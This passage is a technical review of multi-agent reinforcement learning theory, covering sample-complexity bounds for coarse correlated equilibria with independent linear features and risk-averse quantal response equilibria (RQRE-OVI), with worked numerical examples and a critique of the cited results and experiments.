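V-learning's output depends on the states visited earlier in the episode, so it is not a Markov policy, which uses only the current state and step. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) gave the first algorithm that finds a Markov CCE without needing exponentially many episodes in the number of players. Its bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) independently improved this to $H^6S^2\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$. In the example, learning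 a Markov policy takes $10^{11}$ episodes, while V-learning needs $10^8$.

### Separate features for each player

V-learning runs a bandit algorithm in every state, so its bound grows with $S$. The same two 2023 papers replaced the table with features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ that describe the state and player $i$'s own action by $d$ numbers. They assume that if the other players follow fixed policies $\pi_{-i}$, then player $i$ faces a problem that is linear in these features. For the rewards, this means

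$$\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\,r_{i,h}(s,a)=\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top\theta_{i,h}^{\pi_{-i}},$$

and a similar equation holds for the transition probabilities. In a linear Markov game, a change in the others' policies changes the averaged features that player $i$ faces, while the weights stay the same. With separate features, the features stay the same and the weights change.

A full table needs only $d=S\max_iA_i$ separate features, compared with $S\prod_iA_i$ features for joint actions. Cui and colleagues also give examples in which $d$ is much smaller. In a congestion game, players choose sets of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and the reward from each road depends on how many players use it. One feature per road is enough, because the expected reward of a route is the sum over its roads. With 20 roads there may be a million routes, but $d=20$. (Congestion games are potential games,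 so Cui and colleagues can even learn a Nash equilibrium in them, from about $n^2F^2/\varepsilon^3$ rounds with $F$ roads.)

Wang and colleagues warn that if the equation must hold for all Markov policies $\pi_{-i}$, the game is "essentially tabular". To see why, take a state in which the other players' actions affect player $i$'s expected reward, and two of their policies that differ only in that state and give different expected rewards there. The difference between the two reward functions is linear in the features but zero in all other states. Such differences for different states are linearly independent, and the features span only $d$ dimensions, so the others' actions can affect player $i$'s expected reward in at most $d$ states.

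Wang and colleagues therefore require linearity only when the other players follow policies that choose the action with the highest linear score, while Cui and colleagues require it for the policies their algorithm evaluates. For example, if a million states fall into 100 groups of identical states, and all evaluated policies treat the states in a group alike, one feature for each group and action is enough.

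The changing weights make old data misleading, because rewards from earlier episodes reflect what the other players were doing at the time. Both algorithms therefore store old policies instead of old data. At each update, they replay these policies to reach a wide range of states and collect a new dataset while the regression targets stay fixed. If an algorithm updates in each of $T$ rounds, and round $t$ takes $t$ episodes of replay, it needs order $T^2$ episodes in total. Since $T$ must be of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the total is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. Wang and colleagues avoid this by updating only about $\log T$ times. However, their players explore by choosing actions uniformly at random, so the bound on the number of episodes includes a high power of the number of actions.

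*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) removed both drawbacks. The framework of Wang and colleagues requires a deterministic upper bound on each policy's gap. Dai and colleagues show that a random estimate also works if it is very likely to exceed the gap and its average is small, which allows better bandit algorithms to be used. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) gets a simple bound by assuming a simulator that can return to any state the players have already visited.

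The table shows the bounds for finding an $\varepsilon$-CCE, with $A=\max_iA_i$. The example has six players, $d=H=A=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

| Source | Episodes or samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | $n^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $1.3\cdot10^{17}$ |
| Wang and colleagues | $n^2H^6d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $3.6\cdot10^{16}$ |
| Dai and colleagues | Polynomial in $n$, $H$ and $d$, times $1/\varepsilon^2$ | – |
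| *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation*, with a simulator | $n^2H^6d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $3.6\cdot10^9$ |

At this accuracy, the bound of Cui and colleagues is the smaller of the first two when players have 13 or more actions, but both are large. V-learning's bound in the same example is $10^6S$, so features improve on a table only if the game has more than about $4\cdot10^{10}$ states. The bound of Dai and colleagues also hides a factor of $\log S$, which is infinite in a continuous state space. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* lists as an open problem finding a $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound with neither $\log S$ nor a power of the number of actions.

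Recent work extends separate features to robust games, where the transition probabilities may differ from those of a nominal model. In November 2025, *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* still described this combination as an open problem. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) finds an $\varepsilon$-CCE from about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ simulator samples. When the players learn from episodes instead, the regret is of order $dH^2\max_iA_i\sqrt K$, but the players must be able to collect data under shifted transition probabilities as well as the nominal ones.

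Gai and Shi present these as results for large, possibly infinite state spaces, but they assume that the nominal game is linear for every joint policy, the condition Wang and colleagues warn about. By the argument above, the other players' actions can then affect a player's rewards in at most $d$ states, so even if the state space is infinite, the players hardly interact in most of it.

### Stationary policies bring the hardness back

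All these algorithms produce policies for a fixed number of steps. For discounted games that never end, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that finding a stationary CCE, whose policy depends only on the state, is PPAD-hard. This holds even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant error.

Correlation can fail to help when players take turns. If only one player acts in each state and the policy draws a fresh action at every visit, there is never a second action to correlate with the first, so a stationary CCE of such a game is a stationary Nash equilibrium. In the keep-or-send game, which has this structure, player 1's choice in one state depends on how player 2 randomizes in the other and vice versa, so the two states cannot be solved one after the other.

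Step-dependent policies remove this circularity. Backward induction has already computed the next step's values when it reaches a stage game, so one linear program per state and step is enough. In a discounted game, the computation can again stop after $T$ steps, but $T$ may have to be large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted rewards after step $T$ total at most $100\cdot0.99^T$, which first falls below 0.1 at $T=688$. The players then need 688 policies for each state instead of one.

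## Can a smoothed equilibrium replace Nash at each stage?

Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but players need a shared signal to carry them out. In a quantal response equilibrium, players need no signal because they randomize independently, as in a Nash equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, each player sometimes chooses a worse action, but does so less often the lower that action's expected payoff.

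### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to describe people, who rarely optimize perfectly. In its usual form, the logit form, player $i$ takes action $a_i$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a_i)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda\,u_i(a_i',\pi_{-i})\big)},$$

where $u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})$ is the expected payoff of $a_i$ against the others' strategies. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that satisfies this formula for all players at once. The precision $\lambda$ measures how rational the players are. At $\lambda=0$ they choose uniformly at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they approach a Nash equilibrium. Equivalently, each player maximizes expected payoff plus $1/\lambda$ times the entropy of their own strategy, which is 0 for a fixed action and $\log A_i$ for a uniform choice.

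Smoothing removes some of the jumps in equilibrium values that complicated NQOVI's proof. In the cooperation game of Xie and colleagues, where cooperating earns a player $t$ more than defecting, the Nash value falls from about 1 to 0 when $t$ drops from 0.01 to −0.01. With smoothing at $\lambda=10$, each player's probability of cooperating falls only from 0.525 to 0.475, and the value falls from 0.53 to 0.47.

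However, a game can still have several equilibria. The table shows the logit equilibria of the two-by-two game from the background section and the largest best-response gap among them.

| Precision $\lambda$ | Equilibria | Player 1's values | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.64, 0.83, 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 3 | 2, 1, 0.67 | 0 |

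The equilibrium is unique up to a precision of about 1.37. At $\lambda=1$, it is unique because the players hardly coordinate, choosing different actions about half the time. This game is a counterexample to the statement by Gonzales and colleagues that the logit equilibrium is unique in every finite game at every precision.

### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combine quantal responses with risk aversion. In the version with entropic risk, player $i$ maximizes

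$$-\frac1{\tau}\log\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\exp\big(-\tau\,u_i(\pi_i,a_{-i})\big)+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{Entropy}(\pi_i).$$

The first term approaches the expected payoff as $\tau$ goes to 0 and the worst-case payoff as $\tau$ grows. Suppose hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, hunting hare always earns 2, and the partner hunts stag with probability 90%. The expected payoff of stag is 3.6, but its risk-adjusted value is 2.15 at $\tau=1$ and 1.15 at $\tau=2$, so a player with $\tau=2$ values hare more. The players are averse only to randomness they do not control. If they also disliked their own randomizing, an equilibrium might not exist.

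The same value results if an imaginary adversary replaces the opponents' strategy with a worse distribution $p_i$ and incurs a penalty for moving away from the real one. Mazumdar and colleagues use this to compute equilibria by giving each player an adversary, which turns a two-player game into a four-player game. Each player's payoff is their adversary's loss, so the original payoffs cancel when the losses are added up. The opponent's real strategy enters a player's problem only through the penalty. If the smoothing is strong enough to offset the penalty's curvature, the marginals of any coarse correlated equilibrium of the four-player game form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQRE) of the original game. The players can reach an RQRE by running no-regret algorithms, which keep a player's average loss close to that of the best fixed strategy.

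For logit responses and a penalty based on reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, the condition for two players is

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2\le\tau_1\tau_2.$$

The conditions do not depend on the payoffs. Roughly, they require players to be at least as risk-averse as they are precise. Mazumdar and colleagues found parameters that satisfy their conditions and reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%.

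The theorem makes an equilibrium computable but does not guarantee that it is unique. In *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) use a stronger property, strong monotonicity, which makes the equilibrium unique, and prove that a Q-learning algorithm for discounted two-player games converges to an RQRE. Nash Q-learning cannot have such a guarantee, because Q-values alone do not determine the Nash policy in the keep-or-send game. With logit responses, the Q-values determine the policy, since a player sends with probability 2/3 exactly when sending is worth $(\log 2)/\lambda$ more than keeping.

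The condition above does not cover entropic risk combined with logit responses. The entropic penalty curves too sharply when an opponent's action becomes rare, and no fixed amount of entropy offsets this. Uniqueness can then fail. With $\lambda=10$ and $\tau=2$ for both players, the two-by-two game has one equilibrium close to "both L" and another close to "both R".

### RQRE-OVI

The algorithm of Gonzales and colleagues, RQRE-OVI, keeps NQOVI's regression and the form of its bonus. It changes the following:

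- The stage solver returns an approximate RQRE instead of an exact Nash equilibrium.
- The value of a state is the risk-adjusted payoff plus the entropy term.
- The regression targets can also include aversion to random changes of state.
- The cap on the Q-values rises from $H$ to $B=H(1+\log A/\lambda)$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any player, to make room for the entropy.

With high probability, the regret is at most

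$$\tilde O\big(L_{\mathrm{env}}B\sqrt{d^3H^3K}\big)+KH\big(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{env}}+L_{\mathrm{env}}(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pol}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{eq}})\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{env}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pol}}$ are the errors in estimating the risk from the environment and from the opponents, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{eq}}$ is the stage solver's error. $L_{\mathrm{env}}$ measures how much the environment's risk adjustment can magnify errors. It is 1 for risk-neutral players and for entropic risk.

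For a fixed $\lambda$, the first term has the same order in $d$ and $H$ as the $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$ in NQOVI's theorem. With $d=H=A=10$, an accuracy of 1 and no approximation errors, it gives $1.5\cdot10^8$ episodes at $\lambda=10$ and $1.1\cdot10^9$ at $\lambda=1$, compared with $10^8$ for NQOVI. Part of this comes from an unnecessarily large bonus. Gonzales and colleagues set $\beta$ to about $dB\sqrt H$, but a covering number whose logarithm is of order $d^2$ requires only $dB$. With the smaller bonus, the first term would be about $B\sqrt{d^3H^2K}$, which matches NQOVI with clipping for large $\lambda$.

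The covering lemma has the same gap as NQOVI's, because it compares two Q-tables while holding the policy fixed. If the equilibrium is stable, this gap can be closed without rounding. Suppose a change of $\eta$ in the tables changes the equilibrium strategies by at most $M\eta$. The values then change by at most about $(1+BM)\eta$, so a finer grid covers all value functions and adds only a logarithmic factor. As with rounding, the cover must include the weights of all $n$ players, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order $nd+d^2$. This argument requires a unique equilibrium and an exact solver.

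### Errors that more data does not remove

The second part of the bound grows linearly in $K$ because the algorithm solves new stage games in every episode and the errors may not cancel. As with an approximate Nash solver, the solver's error must shrink like $1/\sqrt K$ to keep the total of order $\sqrt K$.

The number of iterations $T$ this requires depends on the solver. Gonzales and colleagues bound the error of a general no-regret solver by a term proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, so $T$ would have to grow like $K^2$. If the stage games are strongly monotone, other methods reduce the error exponentially, and $T$ needs to grow only like $\log K$.

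Aversion to environmental risk is harder to accommodate because the bound on $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{env}}$ for entropic risk contains the factor $e^{\tau B}$. In the example, $B=12.3$ at $\lambda=10$. With $\tau=1$, an error of 0.1 then requires about $5\cdot10^{12}$ samples of the next state, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This risk adjustment also conflicts with the linear model. Suppose one prototype leads to a state worth 0 and another to a state worth 10. An equal mixture has an expected value of 5, halfway between them, but its risk-adjusted value at $\tau=1$ is 0.69, so the Q-function is no longer linear in the features. Gonzales and colleagues assume linearity at the equilibrium, but their proof also assumes it for the estimates made during learning. The theorem is better supported when players are averse only to the risk from their opponents.

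### When the equilibrium is stable

The stability result of Gonzales and colleagues says that if no entry of the Q-tables changes by more than $\eta$, the RQRE strategies change by at most

$$\frac c\mu\,\eta,\qquad \mu=\frac1\lambda+\tau\alpha,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ measures the curvature of the risk penalty. By this formula, more smoothing (a smaller $\lambda$) and more risk aversion (a larger $\tau$) both make the equilibrium more stable. Some of the paper's remarks have both directions reversed, but the definitions above support this reading.

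The result cannot hold for all games, because $\mu$ is positive even in the two-by-two game at $\lambda=2$, which has three equilibria. A positive $\mu$ ensures that each player has a unique, smooth response to the others' strategies, but it does not ensure a unique equilibrium, which the detailed proof assumes separately. In the two-by-two game, a change in one player's strategy moves the other's response by at most $3\lambda/4$ times as much. For $\lambda<4/3$ this factor is below 1, so there is only one equilibrium, and it changes smoothly with the payoffs. At higher precision, a solver may again jump between equilibria.

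### How far the result is from Nash

The regret bound counts what players could gain in the smoothed, risk-adjusted game. For risk-neutral players with logit responses, we can convert this into a bound on the ordinary best-response gap. In an exact equilibrium $\pi$ of the smoothed game, no deviation increases the sum of reward and entropy bonuses. The deviating policy's own bonuses are never negative, so

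$$V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)\le V_{i,1}^\pi(s_1)+\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi\sum_{h=1}^H\mathrm{Entropy}(\pi_{i,h})\le V_{i,1}^\pi(s_1)+\frac{H\log A_i}{\lambda}.$$

The gap is therefore at most $(\log A_i)/\lambda$ per stage. This bound is somewhat loose for a single stage game. With ten actions, it gives $2.3/\lambda$, while the worst case is $1.1/\lambda$. The calculation is for payoffs on their original scale. Dividing them by $H$ before applying the logit formula has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $H$.

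Over $K$ episodes, Nash regret can thus exceed the smoothed regret by up to $KH\log A/\lambda$, which again grows linearly in $K$. With $H=A=10$, keeping this gap below 0.5 per episode requires $\lambda\ge46$. This needs little extra data, because $B$ rises only from 10 to 10.5.

Raising the precision $\lambda$ can weaken the stability guarantee and make the equilibrium harder to compute. With $\tau=0$, the factor $c/\mu$ in the stability result is proportional to $\lambda$, and the equilibrium may no longer be unique. If we multiply the payoffs in the two-by-two game by 5, so that they reach $H=10$, the equilibrium stops being unique at $\lambda\approx0.27$. At that precision, the bound on the gap over ten such stages is 25, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 10. At $\lambda=46$, the game has three smoothed equilibria that are almost the same as its Nash equilibria.

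Smoothing also doesn't remove the computational hardness. A logit equilibrium with $\lambda=(\log A)/\eta$ is an $\eta$-Nash equilibrium of the stage game. A solver that could find one in every game in time polynomial in $\lambda$ and the number of actions would therefore solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time.

Risk aversion does not solve this problem. To approach Nash, the precision $\lambda$ must grow while the risk aversion $\tau$ goes to 0, but the two-player condition $\lambda_1\lambda_2\le\tau_1\tau_2$ requires risk aversion to grow with precision. The equilibria that risk aversion makes computable in all games therefore do not approach Nash equilibria of the original game.

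### The case for robustness

Gonzales and colleagues argue that exact Nash is the wrong target when the payoffs are estimates. A Nash solver can turn small estimation errors into large policy changes, and its solution is optimal only if the other players behave as predicted. A risk-averse player instead prepares for a range of behaviour around the prediction, which offers some protection against unfamiliar partners.

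Gonzales and colleagues tested this in two cooperative environments, using NQOVI and a risk-neutral version of their algorithm, QRE-OVI, as baselines. One environment was a stag hunt on a 9×9 grid, in which two agents collect resources and then meet. Each meeting has the payoffs of the hunting example above. The other was Overcooked, in which two agents share a small kitchen to cook and deliver soup. They trained each version only once, for 5,000 episodes.

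In these experiments, low values of the risk parameter produced the cautious agents, so the parameter apparently corresponds to $1/\tau$. The reported rationality parameter (0.05 or 0.1, depending on the passage) is probably also an inverse, $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, a payoff advantage of 4 would make an action only 1.5 times as likely, and play would be too random for reliable coordination.

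| Test | Stag hunt | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (agents trained together) | The least cautious RQRE agents hunted stag and earned about 60 per team. The most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. Both baselines were in between. | RQRE-OVI and QRE-OVI had similar returns. NQOVI learned more slowly and reached lower returns. |
| Partner sometimes repeats a fixed action | Cautious agents kept most of their return. The others lost much more. | With 30% such actions, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return. NQOVI, QRE-OVI and the less cautious agents kept less than 40%. |
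| Partner trained with another algorithm | Not reported | Moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much as their NQOVI partners. |

QRE-OVI did about as well as NQOVI with unfamiliar partners, so Gonzales and colleagues attribute the advantage to risk aversion rather than smoothing.

The stag-hunt results measure robustness relative to each agent's own starting point. A pair that earns 60 can lose half its return and still earn more than a cautious pair that loses nothing. In Overcooked, both agents receive the same reward for each delivery, so a difference between partners must come from the individual bonuses for steps such as fetching a plate. The RQRE agent's two- to threefold advantage shows that it collected more of these bonuses, but not that the pair delivered more soup.

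The experiments also do not test the regret bound, because they used a bonus multiplier of $\beta=0.1$. For the stag hunt, which has 200 features and 75 steps, the theorem would require a multiplier of more than 100,000, even ignoring constants and logarithms.
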